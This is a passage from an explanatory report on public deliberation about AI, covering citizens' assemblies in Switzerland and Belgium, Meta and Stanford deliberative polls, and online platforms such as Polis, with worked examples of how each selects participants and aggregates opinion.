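Interest in the subject affects who volunteers, and organisers can correct for this with a quota on opinion. *Creating pathways to just and sustainable food systems with citizen assemblies* reports that the recruiters for Climate Assembly UK considered attitudes to climate change alongside age, education and other traits. Organisers of an assembly on AI could ask volunteers a question from a recent national poll and choose members to match its results. With the AP-NORC figures, 26 of the 40 seats would go to people who think AI is developing too quickly, 3 to people who think it is developing too slowly, and 11 to everyone else. The quota would guarantee seats for the smallest group, which a random draw might miss, and make it harder for either side to dismiss the result as the work of its opponents.

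One objection to quotas on opinion is that many people have no firm view on AI, so the answer they give at recruitment may not mean much. Members might also feel obliged to defend the view they were selected for. Organisers can avoid this by asking the question among several others and never telling members who answered what. A quota on opinion also needs a recent poll, since views of a new technology can change within months.

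A harder problem is that people may not voice the opinions for which organisers recruited them. The 2021 Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis was a citizens' assembly of 100 people from around the world. In their evaluation, *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) found that 32% of members had said that climate change was not a global crisis, close to the target of 33.1%. Yet nobody denied climate change in the discussions the evaluators studied. This is partly because a person can think that climate change is real without calling it a global crisis, but the evaluators also suspected that the choice of expert evidence had narrowed the debate. Opinion quotas therefore work only if the evidence includes material that each side can use to argue its case. An assembly on AI could likewise recruit people who want faster development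 and then brief them as if their view were eccentric.

### A lottery for the whole world

There is no list of everyone on Earth, so the Global Assembly's organisers began by choosing places. The Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* describes how they used NASA population density data to pick 100 points on the globe by lottery. Places with more people were more likely to be picked, with a cap for populous countries. China and India each received 18 points and the United States 5. A local organisation near each point, called a community host, then recruited candidates. The recommended number was four to six per point, and the full pool came to 675 people. A second lottery selected one person for each point, so that the 100 members matched the world's population by gender, age, education and opinion on climate change.

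They did match it closely, but with only 100 seats for nearly eight billion people, each seat represented almost 80 million. Members came from just 49 countries and territories. The lottery missed Haiti, the Bahamas and the Pacific islands, which are among the places most exposed to climate change. Democracy Without Borders describes a successor assembly of 105 members that met online from January to March 2026. The organisers of that assembly adjusted the lottery to slightly over-represent vulnerable regions, according to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*. Organisers of a global assembly on AI would find this harder to copy, because there is no agreement on which places AI will affect most.

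Recruitment was also less random than the word "lottery" suggests. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between a host and a candidate, and hosts were supposed to knock on doors or approach people in the street. Covid-19 lockdowns often made that impossible. One host in a Latin American city considered it too dangerous to approach strangers, and hosts in authoritarian countries found it difficult to ask random people to join a political event. Many hosts instead recruited people they knew, including friends and colleagues from civil society groups. Curato and colleagues observe that this favours people with useful connections, which goes against the purpose of a lottery, but also that everyone in a close-knit community knows the host, so a rule written for strangers in a large city does not fit. Both points are fair, but the first is more serious for an assembly on AI, because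 someone who knows the staff of a charity that runs computer classes is likely to have heard more about AI than their neighbours.

### Language, internet access and pay

Choosing people to take part is of little use if they cannot follow the discussion. The Global Assembly used English as its common language, and 64% of members needed a translator. Some translators reduced long personal stories to one sentence, and a member in South Asia noticed a translator adding his own opinions. English speakers seemed more confident and appeared to dominate some conversations. Discussions about AI would present the same difficulty, and their technical terms may have no settled translation in many languages.

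The meetings took place online. Some members joined from home on a laptop, while others borrowed generators because of power cuts or travelled at night to reach a town with a connection. Hosts lent tablets and microphones and kept their offices open late, but this only helped where there was a network. In an online assembly on AI, the people excluded would also be those with the least experience of the technology, and their views may well differ from everyone else's.

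Every member received 600 US dollars for 68 hours of meetings over 11 weeks, or just under $9 an hour. That is below the minimum wage in some countries and a large sum in others. Members in conflict zones or places with poor internet connections spent part of the money on equipment or a safe venue. Farmers and casual workers, unlike members with secure jobs, could lose income by attending. It would be fairer to pay everyone the same fee and cover equipment, travel and lost earnings separately.

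The evaluators mainly interviewed members from disadvantaged backgrounds, so they cannot show how common these difficulties were. Their lead author had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, but the team still criticised the assembly. They advise designing the process around the members who face the greatest obstacles. For a global assembly on AI, that would mean choosing the languages and testing the connections before the lottery, and reserving enough money for whichever places are drawn.

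### People who cannot be sampled

A lottery cannot select people who have not been born, although they may live with transformative AI for longer than anyone alive today. The Global Assembly's age targets covered only people aged 15 and over, so its sample also excluded most children. Organisers can include children by lowering the minimum age or holding separate sessions for them. Participants in the Edinburgh Exchange wanted children to have a voice in any standing assembly on AI.

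To represent future generations, organisers could ask a few members to argue as if they lived in 2100. This might raise concerns that others had overlooked, but those members would be guessing, and their agreement would not count as anyone else's consent. It may be more useful for the whole assembly to consider whether later generations could reverse each recommendation. They could easily change a rule about AI in school exams, for example, but might be unable to undo the release of a system that nobody can control. An assembly could require a larger majority, such as three-quarters of members instead of half, before it recommends anything irreversible.

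## How do citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls on AI work?

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls prepare participants in much the same way. Assembly members then write and vote on a text together for the commissioning body, whereas poll participants fill in questionnaires alone, and the commissioning body receives the results as percentages.

An assembly usually has six stages. Organisers first brief members on the subject and the main disagreements about it. Members question experts, then discuss the subject in small groups, where a facilitator keeps time and encourages quiet people to speak but does not join the debate. Each group drafts proposals. All members then meet in a plenary to amend the proposals and vote on them, and the organisers publish a report.

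### Four days in French-speaking Switzerland

The Swiss assembly of November 2025 went through the first five stages in two weekends, and the organisers published the report in February 2026. The EPFL AI Center, part of a federal university in Lausanne, ran the assembly with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, an association that specialises in assemblies chosen by lottery, designed the process. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Of the people who received a letter, 734 answered a questionnaire about AI, 177 of those volunteered for all four days, and 40 took part.

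On the first day, members talked in small groups about why they had come and how they used AI. They agreed on rules for the discussions, including balanced speaking time and confidentiality. After Marcel Salathé's introductory talk on AI, they met two members of the national parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens, to discuss regulation, data security and digital sovereignty. Before going home, they began noting down messages for the preamble to their report.

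The second day began with the "power walk", an exercise meant to make members aware that some people find it easier to speak up than others. Salathé spoke again, as did Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++, and both took questions. The groups then wrote down what they had learned, proposed issues and held a preference vote. When members returned two weeks later, they settled on five issues and formed a working group for each. Each group set one or two objectives.

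Members drafted their proposals on the last day, some addressed to society and others to policymakers. The plenary debated the drafts and voted when it had to choose between them. The wording was edited on a large screen in front of everyone so that no organiser could change it afterwards. This is a good safeguard, but members had only about a day to write policy on five large subjects. They worked in separate groups, so a member of the group on work could influence the proposals on cybercrime only in the plenary.

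Some of the members' proposals are more specific than others. Members asked for a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and a right for authors to refuse the use of their work by AI. They also wanted an official label for things made by humans, and more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatres so that people would keep meeting in person. Officials could start work on any of these, but other proposals, such as strengthening national and international research, leave nearly all the details undecided. The report gives a total of 20 proposals, although its English translation includes only 19, and it does not give the vote on each. Officials therefore cannot tell whether nearly every member or only a bare majority supported the proposed levy on companies whose AI destroys jobs.

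Of the 40 members, 39 completed an exit survey. Their average satisfaction with the final report was 10.4 out of 11, and on average they said they now viewed AI more favourably. Nobody surveyed a comparable group of non-participants, so it is hard to say how much of that change came from the assembly. The EPFL AI Center also funded the assembly, together with the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz.

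No public authority commissioned the assembly, so none had to reply to its proposals. The EPFL AI Center describes the proposals as a basis for academic, institutional and political debate. In the center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, Salathé says he hopes to extend the process to all of Switzerland's language regions.

### Three weekends in Brussels

Belgium's foreign ministry hired three firms to run a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, when the country held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. The presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* reports that the organisers sent 16,200 letters, received 1,170 enrolments and chose 60 people. All 60 came on the first day, and only three dropped out later. Each member received 320 euros and could speak in their own language throughout, and parents of young children had free child care.

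The ministry wanted to know how members thought AI should develop in Europe and what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. The organisers asked for a vision rather than recommendations, because they feared that technical advice would soon be out of date. They had members spend the first afternoon trying out 15 AI applications in fields such as health, defence and job placement, instead of opening with a lecture that would have told them which problems were important. Members wrote down their questions, and experts answered them the next morning.

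This gave members more control over the agenda than the Swiss had on their first day. But demonstrations also shape opinion, because they can show a working product's benefits more easily than a risk such as mass unemployment.

On the second weekend, members rotated between groups on themes they had chosen, including work, climate, health and democracy, and listed what they did and did not want from AI in each. They also heard a presentation on the AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject, and questioned the state secretary for digitalisation. On the third weekend, experts criticised the draft before members finalised it. This step, which the Swiss timetable did not include, can catch factual errors while members can still correct them.

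Members then voted on each of nine key messages. They wanted AI to help people at work without replacing them, and warned that the power of a few mostly non-European companies could endanger democracy. They suggested that a tax on robots might pay for retraining. All nine messages passed almost unanimously, and the report records why members abstained or voted against. Some thought they knew too little about the economic system to say anything useful. Another objected to making polluters pay for AI's environmental costs, because it is unclear whether the polluter is the developer or the user.

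A seven-member oversight committee met four times to advise on the method, and its members could watch the sessions. They included people from the European Commission, universities, a Hungarian civic organisation and Microsoft, and one worked partly for the foreign ministry. The committee was also asked to promote the panel. It would have been better to give that job to someone else, since people who publicly promote a process have a reason to play down its faults.

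The organisers measured members' attitudes at the start and end, on a scale from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). Average agreement with "I trust artificial intelligence" rose from 2.6 to 3.8. Worry about AI's development fell from 3.5 to 2.8, and agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. Trust in the federal government hardly changed (2.9 to 3.0), but members became more confident that people chosen by lot could develop a vision on complex issues (3.8 to 4.4). This survey also had no control group, though news alone seems unlikely to have caused such large shifts in two months.

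The fall in concern about employment is odd, because the panel's message about work includes rising unemployment and loss of pay among the risks the EU must anticipate. Members may have concluded that AI would threaten jobs only if governments failed to prepare. Or a few members may have cared strongly about unemployment, and the others saw no reason to remove it. A jointly written report can include a concern without showing how many people share it.

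### What the Belgian government did next

The ministry's next steps were to publish the report in May 2024 and plan a closing event for 25 May. Members had asked decision-makers to follow up their work, but the timing made this difficult. Negotiations on the AI Act had already ended, so the panel could not influence its text. Belgium held a federal election on 9 June and handed over the presidency at the end of that month. Few journalists had attended the sessions, though they were invited every weekend, so there was little public pressure on the next government to respond.

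Asking for a vision also made uptake harder to trace than it would be for a specific proposal such as a robot tax, which a minister can accept or reject and explain why. No minister would reject a call to "invest in current and future generations", and almost any education budget could count as carrying it out.

### How a deliberative poll works

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, led by James Fishkin, runs deliberative polls on many subjects. Since 2023 it has worked with Meta on a series about AI called Community Forums. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the October 2023 forum, which asked what principles should guide AI chatbots.

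The polling company YouGov surveyed about 16,000 members of its online panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and put the other 1,502 in a control group. Of those invited, 1,545 deliberated, with between 336 and 414 in each country. In the control group, 1,108 people completed both surveys without receiving a briefing or joining any discussion.

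Participants could read or watch a briefing that gave arguments for and against each of 38 proposals. Over one weekend, they discussed the proposals by video in their own language. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports 166 groups of about ten people. Stanford's software moderated the groups in place of a human facilitator. It managed the queue of speakers, prompted those who had said nothing, intervened when someone was uncivil, and moved the group on to the next proposal. Towards the end of each session, the group agreed on questions for a panel of experts who disagreed with one another. After the last session, everyone took the survey again.

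Participants never have to agree on anything, so they face no pressure to settle on vague wording, and the results show when a proposal splits them evenly.

### Why the control group matters

Suppose that 50% of participants support a proposal before the event and 62% support it afterwards. The organisers might report a gain of 12 points. But people follow the news between the two surveys, and answering questions about AI may itself make them think. If support in the control group rises from 50% to 55% over the same period, influences of this kind account for 5 of the 12 points and taking part accounts for the other 7:

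(62 − 50) − (55 − 50) = 7

This method, called difference in differences, assumes that participants' opinions would have changed as much as the control group's if they had not taken part. Chang and colleagues therefore compared the two groups' age, gender, education and initial opinions. But only 39% of the people invited in 2023 took part, while 74% of the control group finished the second survey. People who spend a weekend discussing AI may be more willing than others to change their minds about it.

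The 7-point difference could also be partly due to chance. If each person's two answers are fairly similar (a correlation of 0.6), a sample of 400 participants and 240 controls, close to the American numbers in 2023, gives a margin of error of about 7 points on the difference. The true effect could therefore be close to zero or as large as 14 points. Smaller shifts in a single country deserve little weight.

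The control group also does not show which part of the event changed people's minds. Participants read a briefing, heard experts and talked to one another, while the control group did none of these things. To isolate the effect of discussion, organisers would need another group that read the briefing and heard the experts but did not talk to one another.

### Opinions in Meta's forums

Three of Meta's forums asked participants whether AI had positive effects on their everyday life, work and personal life. The table combines figures for ten national samples from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) with 2025 figures for India from a companion report by the same lab. The figures show changes among participants, without subtracting changes in the control group.

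| Year | Country | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% | +11.7 |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | +11.5 |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8.4 |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1.1 |
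| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | +11.8 |
| 2025 | India | 77.7% | 82.3% | +4.6 |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% | +9.0 |

Participants' views became more positive after deliberation in every poll, though barely in South Africa. But American participants in 2025 were less positive after deliberating than those in 2023 were beforehand. A deliberative poll therefore measures informed opinion at a particular time, and a government that relied on the 2023 figures today would misjudge the public.

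The largest gain for any proposal in 2023 was in Spain, where support for designing chatbots to be humanlike rose from 37.7% to 53.7%. In the United States, opposition to chatbots using past conversations without telling the user rose from 35.7% to 51.8%. American support for preventing entertainment chatbots from answering questions outside their role rose from 42.7% to 58.3%. Most of this last gain reflected a drop in "do not know" answers, which fell by more than 10 points, while opposition fell by less than 3.

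Participants remained divided on other questions. After the weekend, 43.4% of Americans wanted humanlike chatbots and 39.0% did not, compared with 39.6% and 45.4% in Germany. Final support for letting chatbots give answers that some people might find offensive, as long as users know this could happen, ranged from 41.9% in Germany to 50.8% in Spain. About 37% in each country would let informed users do as they like with a chatbot, including having a romantic relationship with it.

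Answers could still depend heavily on wording. In Brazil, 63.7% of participants favoured letting people interact with chatbots in any legal way they wanted, whether or not they were informed. Only 37.7% agreed when the proposal mentioned romance, even though it covered only informed users. A company could quote either figure as the considered view of Brazilians. The Behavioural Insights Team, which worked on the forum with Meta and Stanford, found strong feelings against such relationships in the Brazilian discussions.

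Calling participants "informed" also overstates how much they learned. The briefing contained the answers to five factual questions in the survey. The share who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (to give false information as if it were true) rose from 34.0% to 49.6% in the United States and from 39.5% to 60.0% in Germany. Only 24.4% of American participants correctly answered the question about what data developers use to train language models at the end. People would need more of this knowledge to judge whether a developer's safety test is good enough, though they can say without it whether a chatbot should reveal that it is a machine.

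The October 2024 forum discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for users as well as answering questions. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that about 900 people in five countries considered 19 proposals, with about 1,000 more in the control group. Participants wanted to actively choose what an agent remembered about them, and were uncomfortable with agents that completed tasks without making their actions clear. Fewer participants agreed after deliberation than before that AI would make people less lonely, whereas in 2023 agreement with a similar statement about chatbots had grown in all four countries.

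A November 2025 forum on AI glasses included 319 Americans. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules for the glasses rose from 62.7% to 80.4%. Opposition to glasses that automatically select what to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Participants remained split on whether there should be any rules in private settings, with 45.4% against and 41.4% in favor.

The organisers also asked about a future ten years away in which many people wear such glasses. The answers hardly changed, with 82.6% wanting users to control recording, compared with 85.5% for the present. Participants may have held firm views about privacy, or they may have imagined a world that differed from today's only in how many people wore the glasses. A poll on transformative AI would face a similar problem and would need fuller scenarios, because one sentence about the future is probably not enough to distinguish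 between these explanations.

### An industry-wide forum on AI agents

Also in November 2025, Stanford brought together Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft for a forum on AI agents with 503 participants from the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes the method, which was the same as in Meta's forums. Participants liked agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to these uses if agents protected privacy and asked for approval before the final step. They wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking about their norms rather than guessing from their location or language.

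Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports similar findings and adds that participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Both summaries give no percentages, so they do not show how far opinion moved or how large the minorities were. "More open" could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 45% to 75%, and the difference would matter to a company deciding whether to let an agent make payments.

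An industry-wide forum has an advantage over one run by a single company. If only Meta required its agents to seek approval, it might lose customers to a faster rival, but six companies that have heard the same answer could adopt a common standard. They could also agree to ignore the answer without any of them losing customers.

### Who set the questions and vetted the briefing

Companies have commercial reasons to hold these forums. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* promised the participating companies better "product market fit", meaning products that more people want, and more trust from users. Meta's governance director, Broxmeyer (2024), writes in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that the company publishes the results so that other companies, researchers and governments can benefit.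 These motives affect which questions participants get to consider, though they don't make the answers false.

Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum. The following year, one of the two guiding questions was how AI agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences to users". A participant who thought that agents should not do this at all would have had trouble answering. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* nevertheless concludes that the public in those countries broadly supports a vision of personalised AI. Participants' choices between ways of personalising are useful to a designer, but they are much weaker evidence that people wanted personalisation at all.

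The briefings had more independent scrutiny. In 2023 an advisory committee vetted the material and provided many of the experts. For the industry-wide forum, academics and civic groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), checked the material for balance and accuracy, though CIP was also advising the companies on the forum. Reviewers can correct a one-sided argument, but they usually start from a list of proposals someone else drew up. No one could support a proposal to delay the release of agents until they are safer, for example, unless it was on that list.

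Participants in Switzerland, in Belgium and in all of Meta's samples came to see AI more favourably. Learning about the technology may have made them less afraid of it, because they found it less strange than they had thought. But the organisers in each case either develop AI or wanted it to succeed in their region, and their choice of speakers and examples may have influenced participants' views. The results so far fit both explanations. A forum organised by critics of the industry, using the same method, would help to decide between them.

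### Confident speakers

*Against Deliberation* (1997), by the political scientist Lynn Sanders, argues that discussion favours people who already have advantages. They tend to have had more practice at making calm, general arguments, and others listen to them more readily because of their education, sex or race, whatever the quality of their reasons. Sanders cites research on American juries, in which higher-status members tended to talk more. She suggests giving more room to testimony, where people describe their own experience without having to present it as an argument about the common good. Discussions of AI seem especially vulnerable to this problem, since a software engineer in a group of eight could easily become its authority on everything, including questions of value.

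Facilitation can partly address the objection. Stanford's software limits how much one person can talk by giving each speaker a turn and prompting those who stay silent, but it cannot make the others take a hesitant speaker seriously. If confident people still dominated because others took them more seriously, the rest of the group would tend to move towards their views. The 2023 results allow a rough check of whether this happened.

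Women moved towards men's views on some questions but not on others. In Spain, they did so on whether informed users may have romantic relationships with chatbots, and the gap shrank from about 19 points to 12. In Brazil, however, men's support for humanlike chatbots rose from 59.9% to 62.7% while women's fell from 52.7% to 48.8%. In Germany, men were much more willing than women to accept offensive answers, and the gap barely narrowed. Experience with chatbots may matter more than sex in a discussion about AI. In Germany and the United States, users and non-users generally moved slightly towards each other. In Brazil, non-users moved more than users on most of the questions that divided the two groups.

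These comparisons only partly address Sanders's criticism. They use averages for a whole country, so the effects of dominant speakers who pushed their groups in opposite directions may cancel out. They also cannot show which arguments people might have made but didn't because they felt out of place.

In the Swiss assembly, members rated the mutual respect in their discussions 10.1 out of 11 on average, but one or two unhappy people would hardly affect that average. One Belgian member felt he had barely been able to take part in the debate, even though he had human facilitators, a choice of language and six days in which to speak. He therefore abstained from a key message whose content he agreed with.

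A deliberative poll protects hesitant participants better at the final stage than an assembly does, because each person answers the questionnaire alone and every answer counts equally. In an assembly, people who write quickly and speak well have another chance to influence the outcome when the group drafts its text, and a hesitant member has to object in front of everyone. Assemblies could offer similar protection by holding secret ballots on each proposal and publishing the totals.

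### Proposals or percentages

A government that has already narrowed its options will get more from a deliberative poll than from a citizens' assembly. Even with a perfectly random sample, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points for a poll of about 400 people in a country, compared with about 15 for an assembly of 40. A poll can show how opinion differs between old and young, and its control group gives some idea of what deliberation changed. It also takes each participant only a weekend, while the Swiss assembly took four days and the Belgian panel six.

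Members of an assembly can add conditions to a proposal, but participants in a poll can only respond to the versions the organisers include. In 2023 only 39.6% of Germans wanted humanlike chatbots when the question set no conditions. Support was 57.9% if chatbots told users they were chatbots, and 14.8% if they did not. If the organisers had asked only the general question, they would have reported a divided country and missed a condition that most people could accept.

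An assembly is a better choice than a deliberative poll when nobody yet knows what the options should be, as with many decisions about transformative AI. Its members can combine ideas, attach conditions and explain why they rejected the alternatives.

A commissioning body with enough time could hold an assembly and then put its proposals to a deliberative poll. The Swiss proposal for a levy on companies whose AI destroys jobs would suit this approach. Officials would first have to define a lasting job loss and set a rate, since poll participants cannot judge a levy of unknown size. Assembly members who supported and opposed the levy could write the briefing's arguments for and against it. A few hundred people in each language region would then consider the proposal, alongside a control group. The government would learn whether a proposal that 40 people had accepted in French-speaking Switzerland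 could also win support in Zurich.

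## How do online platforms combine the views of thousands of people?

Assemblies and deliberative polls become expensive as they grow, because every small group needs time together and often a facilitator. Online platforms avoid this by asking people to respond to short statements in their own time and using software to combine the answers. The best known is Polis, open-source software that dates from 2012. Governments, political parties and campaign groups have used it, and the AI company Anthropic used it to consult about 1,000 Americans on principles for a language model.

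### How Polis works

An organiser writes a prompt and usually adds some first statements, called seeds. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on, but cannot reply to one another. Depending on the settings, new statements appear immediately or only after a moderator approves them.

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), a paper by the platform's developers, warns against narrow or leading prompts such as "Should we ban all guns?" By that standard, "Should AI development slow down?" would be a poor prompt. A better one would be "What do you want to happen as AI becomes more powerful?", because it would leave room for ideas that neither side had considered.

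Polis records the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. An invented example with four people might look like this:

| | Companies must publish safety tests | Nobody should build more powerful AI | Every school should have AI tutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Omar | +1 | −1 | +1 |
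| Sara | +1 | +1 | not seen |
| Tom | 0 | −1 | +1 |

The software fills in Sara's missing vote with the average of the other votes on that statement, 0.33. This is a crude guess, since Sara has voted like Mei so far and Mei disagreed. Most votes are missing in real tables. In a Taiwanese discussion of ride-sharing, the average participant voted on only about 5% of the 197 statements, according to *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022).

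Next, the software turns the table into a flat map. With 100 statements, each participant has 100 coordinates, too many to picture. A standard technique called principal component analysis finds the direction along which participants differ most, then a second direction, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. These two directions become the map's axes, and people who vote alike appear near each other.

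Filling gaps with averages pulls people who have voted little towards the middle of the map. Polis corrects for this by multiplying their distance from the centre by the square root of the total number of statements divided by the number they voted on. For Sara, that is the square root of 3/2, or about 1.22. (A real conversation would have many more statements, and Polis generally leaves out anyone who has cast fewer than seven votes.)

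Finally, Polis looks for groups on the map using a method called k-means. For a given number of groups, k-means places that many centres and assigns each participant to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its participants, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two to five groups and keeps the number that gives the most compact and clearly separated groups. It also lists the statements that best distinguish each group from everyone else.

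### Uber in Taiwan

The ride-sharing discussion took place in 2015 as part of vTaiwan, a public consultation process. Nearly 2,000 people took part, including taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and about 100 of them wrote statements. Moderators removed unclear, irrelevant and repetitive statements, and the software dropped people who had cast too few votes, which left 98 statements and 1,238 participants.

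Polis sorted participants into one group that favoured Uber and one that opposed it. Opponents tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners, but didn't dispute that taxi services could improve. Both groups wanted Uber's drivers to have liability insurance. Small and colleagues argue that a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed these subtleties. This is plausible, because a pollster would have had to think of the insurance question first, whereas participants on Polis could raise it themselves.

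However, the map left out most of the differences between participants. Its first direction, which separated supporters of Uber from opponents, captured 22% of the variation in votes. The second, which seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation, captured 6.2%. The other 72% or so played no part in forming the groups. A map of opinion on transformative AI might leave out even more, since views on jobs, privacy and loss of control may be only weakly related. Two people who agree about jobs but not about the risk of catastrophe could be placed in the same group.

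### The consensus score

To find bridging statements, Polis calculates this fraction for each group and multiplies the fractions together:

(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

Small and colleagues give this formula and call the result group-aware consensus. Passes count as votes, so they lower the score. *Group Informed Consensus*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, explains that the formula adds the 1 and 2 so that a group that has not voted on a statement gets a neutral one half. The added numbers also stop a single vote from counting as unanimous support, since one agreement out of one vote gives two-thirds.

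Suppose that a large group casts 98 votes on each of two statements and a small group casts 18:

| | Large group | Small group | Score | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 80 agree: 81/100 = 0.81 | 8 agree: 9/20 = 0.45 | 0.81 × 0.45 = 0.36 | 88 of 116 (76%) |
| Statement B | 60 agree: 61/100 = 0.61 | 14 agree: 15/20 = 0.75 | 0.61 × 0.75 = 0.46 | 74 of 116 (64%) |

Statement B wins, although 14 more people agree with A. The Computational Democracy Project intends this outcome because it wants to prevent a tyranny of the majority, so even one small group united against a statement can keep its score low. For statement A, one more person agreeing in the small group would raise the score nine times as much as one more in the large group.

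Whether this is fair depends largely on how the organisers recruited participants. If anyone could join, the large group may be large only because its supporters heard about the conversation first. Ignoring group size then stops the better-advertised side from winning every time. But if the participants are a representative sample, group sizes indicate how common each view is among the public, and a ranking that puts B first hides that A is more popular. A commissioning body should see the score alongside the level of agreement in each group and overall.

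### Other ways to measure common ground

Polis can give a statement a higher score when most of the larger group does not support it. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) imagine a group of 70 people and a group of 30, with 60 of the 100 supporting a statement. If support is 60% in each group, the Polis score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, leaving aside the added 1 and 2. If everyone in the smaller group supports the statement but only 30 of the 70 in the larger group do, the score rises to 0.43.

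Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, would score the first pattern higher. Participants write opinions in their own words and vote on a few of other people's, and the software infers the missing votes (*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, 2026). *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) defines the score as the lowest level of agreement in any group, which gives 0.6 for the first pattern and 0.43 for the second. The organisers usually choose the groups beforehand, for example by age or nationality. This makes the groups easy to explain, but the organisers may miss a division they did not expect.

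Both scores depend on how participants are grouped. Suppose Polis had split the large group from the earlier example into two groups of 49. Statement A has 40 supporters in each, while B has 45 in one and 15 in the other. With the same votes, A now scores 0.29 and B 0.21, so A wins.

The number of groups in a Polis report depends partly on timing, because Polis updates its groups as votes arrive and starts each calculation from the previous one. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 voters each. When he recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, the result matched the published number in only 70 of the 112 conversations he could compare. He does not claim that his numbers are better. Polis also always divides participants into at least two groups, even when they largely agree.

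Blair and colleagues propose dividing participants in many ways instead of one. For each statement, their method separates the people who agree with it from those who disagree, checks how well every other statement does with both groups, and averages the results. A statement scores highly if it wins support from both sides of many disagreements. In their tests, the rankings were also less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's.

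A platform could aim to represent each sizeable group instead of looking for what the groups have in common. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* draws on a rule from election theory, under which a list of ten statements may not leave out any group that makes up a tenth of the participants and agrees on some statement. In a randomised trial by Venkat (2024), cited by Gelauff, people felt better represented by a summary made with a method from this field than by the Polis summary. A government choosing a rule for everyone needs common ground, but one that wants to know who would object also needs the statements that divide people.

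### Choosing between two ideas at a time

Polis does not show which of several popular ideas matters most. Most people might agree that AI should help cure diseases, that companies should test it thoroughly and that it should not destroy jobs. A minister who cannot pursue all three would not learn from this which to put first.

In pairwise voting, participants see two ideas and choose the one they prefer, then see another pair. The website All Our Ideas works this way, and Small and colleagues consider it better than Polis for ranking ideas. Participants choosing between faster medical research and a longer safety test, for example, cannot approve of both. With 100 ideas there are 4,950 possible pairs, so each person votes on only a small fraction and the software combines the results.

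But a choice between two ideas does not show whether people like either of them. An idea could win most of its contests because the others are worse. Pairwise voting also does not protect small groups. If everyone in the earlier large group preferred A to B and everyone in the small group preferred B, A would win by 98 votes to 18. Organisers could first use Polis to find ideas that every group accepts, then use pairwise voting to rank them.

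### The Global Civic Debate of 2017–18

The Future Society's *A Global Civic Debate on Governing the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes an early attempt to discuss AI online across several countries. The debate ran for seven months in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Russian, and involved about 2,200 participants and 21 events. The organisers counted 1,291 written proposals and 2,074 votes, then drew out seven main insights and wrote recommendations for policymakers.

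The insights from the debate included anxiety about humans losing control of important decisions, and hopes that AI would help with poverty and climate change. In another insight, the organisers described building trust in AI as "a universal desire". Because people chose whether to join, the debate could not establish that the desire was universal, however many languages it used.

There were also too few votes to rank the proposals, let alone to compare Chinese speakers with French speakers. On average, there was less than one vote per participant and about 1.6 votes per proposal. One of the seven insights was that blockchain, a technology for keeping shared records, might help to govern AI. The vote totals cannot show whether this idea was popular among participants or only among a few enthusiasts.

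### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has since built a more regular way to ask the public about AI. Its Global Dialogues collect responses from thousands of people in more than 70 countries about the future they want. CIP's *Global Dialogues Challenge* says that the organisation uses the results in developing and testing AI systems and in policy work. CIP also publishes the data, so outsiders can check its conclusions or use it to answer their own questions.

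The rounds cover many countries but include few people from each. The ninth round averaged only 16 participants per country, and even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. A single round can reveal a concern that appears in many places, but it can't show that Kenyans are more worried than Norwegians. Combining several rounds would help if the questions and recruitment method stayed the same.

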